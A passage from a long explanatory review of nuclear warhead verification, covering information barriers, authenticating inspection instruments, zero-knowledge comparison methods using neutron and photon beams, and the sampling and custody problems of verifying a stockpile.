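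By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model verification agreement, but the initiative ended in 2002 without one in force. Shea blamed the new Bush and Putin administrations, and a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 that had drawn political attention away. Cliff and his colleagues add that the United States planned to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative on the agency's board also tried and failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement.

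The working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. That is hard to reconcile with two questions that Cliff and colleagues list as unanswered when the work stopped: what would happen if an item failed the test, and how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with the instrument. The group had considered letting the IAEA build the instrument, but the states' review might have taken 18 months. It preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine, and the rest would stay under seal.

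### The Russian instrument at Sarov

Joint work on an instrument continued after the initiative ended. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov built a system called AVNG to check the initiative's three plutonium attributes. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests for American observers in June 2009.

The instrument was in a secure area that the Americans could not enter. They sat in a conference room and watched the morning's video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to do things such as smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording.

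The table shows the plutonium sources that the operators measured and the lights that a working system should display.

| Source | Plutonium present | Isotope ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

All the results were correct, including one for an imitation source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The listed measurements did not include a fourth source, of 2 kg with a ratio of 0.10, which was right at both limits and would have been the hardest to classify.

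The operators also tested the safeguards. They opened the door to the electronics room in secure mode, opened the measuring chamber during a run, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time the system shut down as designed.

AVNG's design dealt with one form of cheating that the American demonstration had left open. An instrument that can detect when it is in secure mode might give correct results only in open tests. In AVNG, grooves in a container identified its contents as unclassified, and this signal went to a control computer, while a separate computer took the measurements. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that information could travel from the measuring computer to the control computer but not back. The measuring computer therefore could not tell a test source from a secret object. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the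 finished machine contained no other connection and that the control computer did not alter the results.

On the third day, the operators filled in the groove on one container, so that the system treated a test source as classified. AVNG never measured a real weapon component during the demonstration.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

The first two projects involved only nuclear powers and the IAEA. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began jointly investigating whether a state without nuclear weapons could help build and trust a barrier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help such states acquire weapons, so a leak to a Norwegian inspector could break the treaty as well as expose a British secret.

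The two countries each built a prototype from a joint design. The prototypes detected only cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for the nuclear material in a mock weapon. The electronics used ordinary commercial parts and erased the data after each result. Inspectors could ask the host to swap a module before use and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, where tampering would matter most.

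A later version measured real plutonium and tested whether the share of plutonium-239 was high enough for weapon-grade material. In autumn 2012 the team took it to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured samples of several hundred grams with different isotope ratios. The team changed the analysis as a result of these tests and checked the changes in 2014 against internationally recognized standards.

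*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for the treaty's review conference, says that the team wrote the software twice, once in Ada, a high-level language, and once in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. Assembly code corresponds closely to the processor's instructions. Ada is easier to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into those instructions, so an inspector also has to trust the compiler.

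By 2015 the barrier could identify weapon-grade plutonium in the laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They had not worked out how to interpret a red or green light when nobody outside the host country knew what was in the container.

In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site to plan where they would use a detector. For security reasons, the hosts would not discuss how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether the detector would work properly or how somebody might fool it. They also knew too little about the room to rule out a rigged measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy, and would have done so even if they had trusted the detector completely.

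### Who has the instrument last

Nuclear powers have tended to insist on manufacturing any instrument that inspectors use on their warheads, according to Cliff and colleagues. The American working group on information barriers, set up in 1998, adopted the principle of "host supply". Fuller explained that both sides would develop and build the instrument together, but the host would have the last private access to it before the measurement. He called authentication the major unresolved issue for information barriers.

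The host and the inspectors each want to be the last to examine the instrument privately before it is used, but only one side can be. The problem gets worse after the measurement, because the instrument may contain classified data, which gives the host reason to keep it. If the host examines the instrument last and then keeps it, an inspector can't take it apart just before use or examine it afterwards.

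New START's inspectors faced a milder form of this problem. According to Vavrek and colleagues, they had to send their detectors to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could examine the equipment for eight hours and partly dismantle it with an inspector present, and it kept the equipment between visits. The inspectors checked a detector mainly by holding a radioactive source near it and seeing whether the count rose, which was reasonable for a simple neutron counter.

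Testing would not be enough to establish trust in an information barrier, because a hidden function could give correct answers in every test and change the result only during a real inspection. Reading the source code would not rule this out, because the host could alter the processor or the software libraries the program uses. Vavrek and colleagues propose recording how the whole instrument responds to a secret series of random settings, handing the instrument over for certification, and later repeating the series to look for differences. The method detected two kinds of tampering in the laboratory, but inspectors can use it only if they get the instrument back.

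### Examining a copy

MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos suggest that inspectors could avoid this conflict by examining a different copy of the instrument. The host presents several supposedly identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and others to take home, where they have time to reverse-engineer them completely. These copies never come near a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

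Suppose the host supplies ten copies and has tampered with two. The inspectors use one and take three home. The cheating succeeds without discovery only if they use one of the two altered copies and all three that they take home are clean. The chance of that is

2/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 ≈ 13 percent

They have a 53 percent chance of taking home at least one altered copy. Altering more copies, or only one, would not improve the host's odds of success.

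The calculation assumes that the examination finds any tampering and that nobody changes the chosen instrument afterwards. The second is hard to guarantee for a large machine in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues therefore wrote that random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it. They recommended building instruments from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home, but warned that inspectors could lose track of modules that were too small.

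A later paper by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, orders the steps to suit both sides. The host certifies all the copies before the inspectors choose one, so it has already approved whichever copy they use. Both sides then test that copy together, and the spares stay under a joint seal. This is the most convincing of the remedies because it removes the need for each side to be the last to hold the same machine.

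### Simpler electronics

Random selection works only if inspectors can tell whether the copy they take home has been tampered with. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to check one by one. Kütt and Glaser proposed using a processor from the 1970s, the MOS 6502, which has about 4,200. Enthusiasts have photographed it, mapped its circuits and built working replicas. It was designed before anyone had thought of this kind of warhead inspection, so its designers are very unlikely to have built in a secret weakness for that purpose.

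Kütt and Glaser compared the electronics of earlier barriers with their own prototype, IBX II, which runs on an Apple IIe home computer.

| System | Processor | Clock speed | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| UK-Norway Initiative | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

IBX II compares an object with a template of 12 broad energy bins, using a program of about 4,000 bytes. In the main test, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in an inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes.

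The experiment shows that a very old computer is powerful enough for the job. It provides little evidence of how the instrument would perform on warheads, which are much harder to tell apart than these two arrangements. The prototype also needed newly built circuit boards for the detector, and inspectors would still have to confirm that the processor was a real 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy and evidence of a chip's age for this purpose. An old chip is better suited to such checks than a modern one.

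### Joint construction

Building an instrument together gives inspectors a detailed idea of what should be inside it. The Americans at Sarov recognized every component of AVNG because they had discussed its design and testing with the Russians for years. Norway and the United Kingdom also concluded that joint design helps both sides trust a barrier, if they agree in advance on the data it collects and on every part of its hardware and software.

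Knowing an instrument's design does not prove that the instrument in use matches it. Thron and colleagues wrote that authentication would generally not give absolute certainty, and they listed joint design as one of several layers of assurance. Joint design is most useful together with random selection, because inspectors who take a randomly chosen copy home need agreed drawings to compare it with. It also has to start early. If the parties waited until after signing the treaty to choose an instrument, they would lose much of the benefit, because inspectors would have to authenticate a finished product.

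### The state of the work in 2026

No instrument has yet satisfied both hosts and inspectors. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had developed one that the host would accept for measuring classified objects and that also gave inspectors high confidence in the result. In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues still called equipment authentication an open problem, despite field demonstrations in 2020 and 2022.

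The main international forum is the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The United Kingdom and Norway had hoped it would take up their research. The partnership has more than two dozen member countries and has held exercises in dismantling a mock warhead, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. A survey by Hiroshima for Peace shows that the partnership's plans for its third phase still listed information barriers among the gaps left by the first two.

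*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) is about how states bargain over inspections and the tools for them. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation launched its report with the Swiss government on May 5, 2026, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. New START has expired and there are no talks on a successor, so American and Russian inspectors have no occasion to use an information barrier.

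*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that inspectors still cannot completely examine the microscopic circuits in modern digital chips, and tests an information barrier made with analog electronics instead.

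## Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier measures secret details of a warhead and then hides them, so both sides have to trust its electronics. Physicists at Princeton University, and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for ways to compare a warhead with a trusted reference warhead without recording either one's design in readable form.

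### Zero-knowledge proofs

A proof usually shows why a claim is true. For example, someone can prove that a large number is not prime by writing down two smaller numbers that multiply to give it, but this reveals the factors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explained that any such proof can be converted into a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015).

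A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure between two people that relies on random choices. The Princeton team illustrated it with marbles in INMM's workshop proceedings, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). Suppose Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. Out of his sight, she puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He already knew he would find 100 if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing about the 30 from the count.

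If one cup held 40 marbles, Alice could put only 60 in one of the buckets and hope that Bob paired it with that cup. Half the time he would, but otherwise he would find 90 marbles in one bucket and 110 in the other. Her chance of getting through five rounds is 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent.

### The Princeton protocol

The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the counts form an image that would reveal the design, with one pixel for each detector.

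The physicists chose bubble detectors, which are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can expand into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so one tube can add up the neutrons from several exposures without any electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013), in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, and Philippe and colleagues, who later tested the idea, describe an inspection like this:

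1. The inspectors select a reference warhead. The host brings it to a dismantlement facility in a sealed container, together with the items to be checked.
2. The two sides agree on a total count, usually the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspectors announce how they want the containers turned toward the beam.
4. In private, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons until each one lacks only the bubbles that the reference warhead will add. These "preloads" form a negative of the warhead's image and are as secret as its design, so the host covers the tubes.
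5. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes behind which object.
6. The neutron source irradiates each object while both sides monitor its output.
7. Both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about the agreed total.
8. The inspectors can have some tubes put under pressure, which removes the bubbles, and expose them again to check that they work.

Suppose the agreed total for one pixel is 1,000 bubbles. The host preloads 400, the reference warhead adds 600, and the inspectors count about 1,000. An item that lets more neutrons through might add 700, for a total of 1,100.

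Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count. For an expected count of 1,000 bubbles, that is about 32, so a count of 1,100 is about three standard deviations too high. A genuine warhead would produce a deviation that large, in either direction, at a given detector about once in 640 measurements. With the 367 detectors that Glaser and colleagues simulated, a little under half of all images of genuine warheads would contain at least one such deviation. Inspectors therefore have to judge the image as a whole.

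The preload also has to vary randomly. If the host put exactly 400 bubbles in the tube every time, only the 600 added by the measurement would fluctuate. The totals would have a variance of 600 instead of 1,000, and an inspector who saw enough totals could work out the secret number from their spread. If the preload fluctuates around 400 the same way the measurement fluctuates around 600, the totals behave exactly like a single random count averaging 1,000.

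### A cheater's chances

If a dummy adds 700, the host could prepare a preload of 300 for it and one of 400 for the reference warhead. The result depends on which preload the inspectors put behind which object.

| Inspectors' choice | Total for the reference warhead | Total for the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Preloads placed as the host hoped | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |
| Preloads swapped | 300 + 600 = 900 | 400 + 700 = 1,100 |

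The host must prepare the detectors before the inspectors choose, so it has a 50 percent chance of getting the first row. Each further round, with new preloads and a new random choice, halves that chance again. If the host is caught, it also loses some secrecy, because an uneven image contains information about the objects.

Random noise can hide a mismatch and improve the cheater's odds. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the effect. With n objects, including the reference, and a probability β that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the host's chance of escaping in one round is at most

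1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4 percent.

An inspection needs more neutrons to detect a smaller difference. Glaser and colleagues simulated the British Test Object, an unclassified set of concentric shells that includes 7.75 kg of tungsten. They replaced all the tungsten with lead and set the test so that 5 percent of valid items would fail. With a total count of 1,000, they needed only 60 to 65 detectors to detect the lead more than 99 percent of the time. Replacing just 7 percent of the tungsten was much harder to detect. According to the INMM paper, a 95 percent chance of detecting that change might require a total count of 32,000, which reduces the random variation from about 3 percent of the count to 0.6 percent.

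### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the comparison at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They replaced the reference warhead with a pattern of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes under an aluminum hood, and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They preloaded the detectors with the negative of this pattern, then measured an identical pattern and four altered ones. The expected total over ten exposures of each pattern was 1,191 bubbles per detector.

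The test squares the difference between each detector's reading and 1,191, then divides that square by the variance expected from noise. For a genuine match, the results from the seven detectors should add up to about 7.

| Object | Sum | Chance of a sum at least this high from a genuine match |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453.4 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
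| One steel cube added or removed | 132.7 and 87.8 | At most 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The identical pattern produced a flat result, and the larger changes were unmistakable. Inspectors who tolerated false alarms in 5 percent of tests would have caught the aluminum cube, but inspectors who tolerated only 1 percent would have missed it. Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for borderline results like this one.

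The experiment is good evidence that the physics of preloading works, but it used only one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. All the preloads matched the reference, so the experiment did not test the inspectors' random choice.

Fast-neutron imaging also distinguishes poorly between isotopes. A dummy made of reactor-grade plutonium could produce nearly the same image as a warhead of the same shape. The Princeton team planned to add detectors at the side to count neutrons from fission. Replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 would roughly halve the number of fissions caused by the beam. Replacing weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade would change that number little, but reactor-grade plutonium emits more neutrons spontaneously, and the side detectors could count those with the beam off.

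### Nuclear resonance fluorescence

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT proposed comparing warheads using nuclear resonance fluorescence, which responds directly to isotopes. A nucleus can absorb a photon whose energy matches one of its own energy levels, then emit a photon as it returns to its normal state. Each isotope has its own set of these energies.

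The inspectors send photons with a wide range of energies through the warhead. Each isotope removes some photons at energies specific to it, and a larger amount of the isotope removes more. The remaining photons strike a foil containing the same isotopes, which absorbs photons at those energies and emits others toward germanium detectors. Lead shields block radiation traveling directly from the warhead to the detectors. The more uranium-235 the warhead contains, the weaker the uranium-235 signal from the foil.

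The physical encryption works because only the host knows how much of each isotope the foil contains. Suppose the detectors record 300 photons at one of the uranium energies. With nothing in the beam, the foil might have produced 600, meaning the warhead blocked half, or 1,200, meaning it blocked three quarters. An inspector cannot tell which. But if the same foil gives 300 for both the reference warhead and the item being checked, both blocked the same share. Inspectors would repeat the comparison from random directions to catch a dummy with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

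In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tried this at MIT. Their stand-in for a warhead was 3.2 mm of depleted uranium between plastic layers that represented explosives. For the hoax, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They also tested a version with twice as much metal. Each object took about an hour to measure.

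| Object compared with its uranium reference | Difference in uranium signal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Same uranium object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| All lead, measured twice | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| All lead, double thickness | 10.7 |
| Half lead, half uranium, double thickness | 4.6 |

With the alarm set at three standard deviations, every hoax failed and the genuine object passed. Vavrek and colleagues suggested a threshold of five if avoiding false alarms mattered most, but the half-lead hoax would have passed at that threshold.

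Real warheads are much thicker than these objects, and the useful signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those in the experiment. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that the same equipment would need about 22 days of beam time to detect lead substituted for the uranium in a thick warhead model, and more than a year for the worst plutonium model. They calculated that a dedicated facility with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors would cut these times to 15 to 20 minutes and about five hours, respectively, for each orientation. The facility would cost about $5 million. Telling weapon-grade from reactor-grade plutonium would take longer, because they differ much less than plutonium and lead do.

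### Neutron resonances

Nuclei also absorb slow neutrons at particular energies. In neutron resonance transmission analysis, a generator sends a short pulse of neutrons through an object, and a detector records when they arrive. Faster neutrons arrive first, so the arrival time gives each neutron's energy. A dip in the count at a certain time shows which isotope absorbed the missing neutrons.

The most precise measurements of this kind use large research facilities. In *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026), where "SNM" stands for special nuclear material, Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues instead used a commercial neutron generator and a detector only two meters away to measure highly enriched uranium, depleted uranium and reactor-grade plutonium. Each measurement took an hour with the sample in the beam and another hour without it.

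| Isotope | Share measured | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the enriched uranium | 94.6 ± 4.8% | 93.2% |
| Plutonium-239 in the plutonium | 77.0 ± 5.7% | 80.7% |
| Plutonium-240 in the plutonium | 23.0 ± 1.4% | 18.5% |

The system correctly identified both materials, which is encouraging because highly enriched uranium is hard to confirm from its own radiation. But the analysis underestimated the total mass of uranium by about 25 percent, and its error for plutonium-240 was three times the stated uncertainty. The uranium was a foil weighing about 103 grams, and Zalavadia and colleagues have not yet established how thick an object the method can handle.

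Their instrument recorded the full spectrum without encryption. An inspector could calculate the isotopes from the spectrum as they did, so a real inspection would need a way to restrict or disguise the data.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) did both in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. They placed a sheet of partly enriched uranium in the beam as an encrypting mask, a technique Engel and Danagoulian published in 2019. They also built a circuit from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors. It counts neutrons only during agreed periods and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the components handle the detector's raw signal.

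In the main test, one period covered an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other an energy that neither uranium isotope absorbs strongly. Dividing the first count by the second corrects for the total number of neutrons. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a depleted uranium hoax. The difference in standard deviations is

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

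So two counts were enough to expose the hoax, and the inspector never saw a spectrum. But Kowitt and colleagues compared only thin samples at opposite extremes of enrichment, and did not test plutonium or a dummy with the wrong shape. The neutron generator was also unstable. Count rates varied by more than 15 percent in a single day, and the result comes from the two days without this problem. Inspectors would still have to authenticate the circuit and the equipment connected to it, although the circuit's 500 visible parts are much easier to check than a modern chip.

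### What an inspector could still learn

*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), a report on the Princeton method, says the measurements can distinguish real items from altered ones "while revealing zero information". Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues pointed out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, that this is true only if the alignment and the number of neutrons are exactly right.

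If the warhead is slightly to one side of its expected position, its edges show up in the image as lines of high and low counts. If the source delivers too few neutrons, part of the preload shows through, and if it delivered none, the inspectors would see the entire negative.

Small errors leak information gradually over repeated measurements. Suppose the source delivers 1 percent too few neutrons. A pixel with a preload of 400 ends at 994 (400 + 594), and one with a preload of 700 ends at 997 (700 + 297). The random variation of about 32 hides this difference of 3 in any single measurement. But if the same error recurred, an inspector could detect the difference by averaging about 2,000 measurements, and probably fewer by using all the pixels together.

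A failed test reveals more than a passed one. Inspectors would want to see the system reject a fake, but testing a fake with the real preload would expose part of the secret image. An honest host could also expose part of it by accidentally mixing up the detectors. Both the Princeton physicists and the Sandia reviewers suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that inspectors would learn that some counts were wrong but not where. Marleau and colleagues were unsure whether the spread of the counts might still reveal something. Letting the host see the results first would protect the secret, but it would also let the host withhold evidence of cheating.

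The MIT fluorescence method is not zero-knowledge even in theory, because inspectors see the encrypted spectrum. Each isotope produces several signals, and an inspector might combine them to calculate both the warhead's thickness and the foil's. Vavrek and colleagues proposed placing plates of warhead material, also of secret thickness, in the beam. The inspector could then calculate only the combined thickness of the warhead and plates, which is an upper limit on the warhead's own thickness. They left the plates out of their experiment to get a stronger signal.

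Many measurements of one object can also reveal its shape. The MIT method deliberately uses detectors that give one number for the whole object instead of an image. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, studied what someone could learn from a large set of such numbers. Each number is the average share of X-rays that get through:

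average of e^(−A) over all lines from the source through the object

Here A is the total absorption along a line. Countless different objects could produce the same single average, but Fichtlscherer and colleagues used 1,030 simulated values with 1 percent noise to reconstruct the layers of spheres with one, two and three shells.

The reconstruction had advantages that a real inspector might lack. The program assumed that the object was a sphere with its center in a known position, and the simulation left out the encrypting foil. At an hour per measurement, 1,030 measurements would take 43 days of continuous work. The result is therefore a reason to limit the number of measurements in advance, but it does not show that the encrypted method has failed.

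### Measuring the leak

Hosts need a way to compare such risks across very different instruments. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, proposed measuring how much closer an inspection brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. If a warhead property has one true value, the amount learned is

log₂(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability the inspector gave the true value before the measurement and p₁ the probability afterwards. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1 in 8 chance that a warhead contains a certain mass of plutonium, which happens to be correct. If the measurement raises this to 1 in 2, the inspector has learned log₂(4), or 2 bits. If it lowers the probability to 1 in 16, the result is −1 bit, because the inspector is now further from the truth.

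Older measures based on entropy count any gain in certainty as learning, even if the inspector becomes certain of something false. Macdonald and Kemp simulated measurements scrambled by a secret random number, which led the inspector toward a wrong answer. The entropy measure still rose, while Macdonald and Kemp's own measure fell.

What an inspector learns about the secret has, on average, two parts. "Natural" learning depends on how closely the data are related to the secret, and the host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. "Corrective" learning depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were, which the host can only guess. The natural part is therefore the minimum an inspector learns on average, but there is no general maximum. In an ideal Princeton measurement both parts are zero, because the counts follow the same distribution whatever the warhead looks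 like. With an encrypting foil, how much the inspector learns depends on what they already know about warheads and foils.

### Obstacles to use in a treaty

In cryptography, a computer can repeat a zero-knowledge test in seconds. Marleau and colleagues expected each warhead measurement to take between tens of minutes and hours, and thought it would be impractical to take many more than tens of measurements per object. The Princeton protocol also requires the reference warhead itself at every inspection, so both sides would have to guard it between inspections. The MIT methods can reuse a recorded signal from the reference, but only if the foil and the beam stay the same. In the 2018 experiment, day-to-day changes in the beam caused most of the difference between the two measurements of the genuine object.

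These requirements suit a dismantlement plant better than a storage bunker. Even if each warhead took only an hour and was measured in only one orientation, a single machine would need about 108 days of continuous work to check Russia's estimated 2,604 stored warheads.

No treaty has adopted any of these methods. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify nuclear weapons dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another state. Universities cannot test real warheads, so Vavrek and colleagues called for the American weapons laboratories, and possibly the Russian ones, to join the work. Outside the United States, a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy also proposed a zero-knowledge protocol.

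Macdonald and Kemp say fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. A measurement that leaked nothing would remove that objection, but the United States and Russia would still have to agree to limit their reserves.

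## From one confirmed warhead to a verified stockpile

A detector can confirm that one container holds a warhead, but verifying a limit on a stockpile also requires accounting for warheads that the owner never presents for inspection. A declaration is correct if every item on it is what the owner claims, and complete if the owner has left nothing out. Warhead authentication, whether by attributes, templates or a zero-knowledge protocol, addresses only correctness.

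Suppose a state has 3,000 warheads, declares 2,600 and hides the other 400 in an undeclared warehouse. Inspectors could test every declared warhead with a perfect instrument and confirm that all 2,600 were genuine, but they would still miss 13 percent of the stockpile.

### Sampling the declared warheads

Inspectors can check correctness without testing everything. The sampling formula that applied to missiles, 1 − (1 − F)^S, works here too. If 5 percent of the declared items are false and inspectors test 59 at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is

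1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 percent

The table applies the formula to 2,600 declared warheads, about the number Russia is thought to keep in storage. The formula assumes a very large stockpile, so it slightly overstates the work required. The last row is calculated by simple proportion.

| False items among 2,600 | Share | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 10% | 29 |
| 130 | 5% | 59 |
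| 26 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2,470 |

The number of tests needed depends on the share of false items and hardly at all on the size of the stockpile, so 59 tests work about as well for 10,000 warheads as for 1,000. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, pointed out that even a small sample carries some risk for a cheater. With 28 inspections, a state that falsified only 1 percent of its items would have a one in four chance of being caught.

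The arithmetic assumes that the instrument never makes a mistake. If one dummy in ten passed, the 95 percent chance of detection would fall only to 93 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem. The Princeton physicists allowed for 5 percent of genuine warheads to fail in their simulations. At that rate, 59 tests of an honest stockpile would also have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure, so inspectors would have to retest every item that failed.

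Templates may do better than that. In *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, Fetter and Rusek gave results from a demonstration of TRIS, the Sandia template system. The limit for passing is a score of 4. Seven warheads scored between 0.6 and 1.0 against the template for their own type, and no warhead or component scored below 6.4 against any other template.

As with missiles, inspectors can draw only from the owner's list, so they have no chance of testing a warhead at an undeclared site.

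### Baseline declarations and tags

The first step toward completeness is a baseline declaration, in which a state lists what it has when the treaty begins. Fetter wanted it to include every site where the state had designed, built, stored or dismantled warheads, and the location, type, status and serial number of every warhead. He also wanted each warhead's history, from assembly to dismantlement, accidental loss or destruction in a test.

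Inspectors can check whether a country's historical warhead records agree with one another and with old intelligence. If an American satellite photographed warheads leaving a Russian depot, the Russian records for that date should include the shipment. Russia would not know which shipments the satellites had photographed, so it would have a reason to report all of them.

Fetter urged both countries to start early. A state with thousands of warheads and no commitment to give them up has little reason to hide a few hundred, so other states would be more likely to believe its declaration. Both have since dismantled many more warheads without inspection by the other, which makes a full history harder to check.

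Next, each declared warhead would get a tag, a unique identifier that is hard to copy or move. It could be an existing serial number, a pattern in the surface or a bar code under tamper-proof tape. A single untagged warhead would be a violation, so inspectors could detect cheating without knowing how many warheads exist. A cheater would risk discovery by sending untagged warheads through declared depots and repair plants, and would need a second, secret system to look after them.

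Tagging a warhead is harder than tagging a missile. Pomper and colleagues note that safety rules strictly prohibit metal and electronics close to warheads. They suggest etching an identifier on the container, or giving a tag to the escorts who travel with the warhead. A tag on a container identifies the warhead inside only if a seal shows that nobody has opened the container. Fuller wrote that the vast majority of monitoring devices were unproven, and that few had been analyzed to find out how somebody might defeat them.

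### Custody until dismantlement

Tags and seals support a chain of custody, a continuous record of where a warhead has been and who could have reached it. In Fuller's plan, inspectors would read a warhead's tag again when it arrived for dismantlement and compare the warhead with its template. The host's workers would then take it apart in a disassembly cell without the inspectors present. Afterward, inspectors would search the empty cell, then measure and seal the closed containers that came out.

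Fuller preferred a new plant for this, with a design open to both sides and inspectors present from the start of construction. Existing plants also repair and rebuild warheads, which complicates the count. Fetter proposed putting a monitored fence around such a plant and comparing what enters with what leaves. Suppose 100 warheads go in, 10 come out refurbished and 85 plutonium cores leave for monitored storage. If no other cores went in, five warheads or their cores should still be inside, and inspectors can check this when the plant next empties.

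Pomper and colleagues consider staffed gates at storage depots impractical for now because Russia has so many depots. Under the INF Treaty, gate inspections held up shipments of rocket motors for three or four hours or more, and governments would not want warheads to wait that long. Both countries would also resist giving advance notice of shipments because of the risk of theft in transit.

The first Trump administration proposed freezing the number of warheads and monitoring only the gates of the plants that build and dismantle them. Inspectors would have checked that as many warheads returned as left, without establishing the total. According to Pomper and colleagues, even this proved too sensitive for the two sides.

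### Searching outside the declared sites

Under most of these proposals, inspectors could also demand short-notice access to a place that the owner had not declared. Such a challenge inspection could find a hidden warhead, but inspectors would need a lead on where to look. Suppose the 400 warheads in the earlier example are all in one of 10,000 suitable buildings, and inspectors search 20 buildings a year at random. Over 20 years, they would have a 4 percent chance of finding the right one.

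Verification could be harder in practice. Fetter wrote that several warheads would fit in a delivery truck and that any warehouse or basement could hold them, so the number of known bunkers doesn't limit how many a state can hide. A small team could check the hidden warheads occasionally, and some parts would need replacing only every 20 or 30 years. The state could explain gaps in its records by claiming it had lost the warheads on a sunken submarine or destroyed them in tests. Fetter thought that hiding a few dozen warheads, perhaps even a few hundred, would not be technically difficult. Like JASON, he thought discovery would probably depend on an insider, and insiders are more likely to talk in some countries than in others.

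### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

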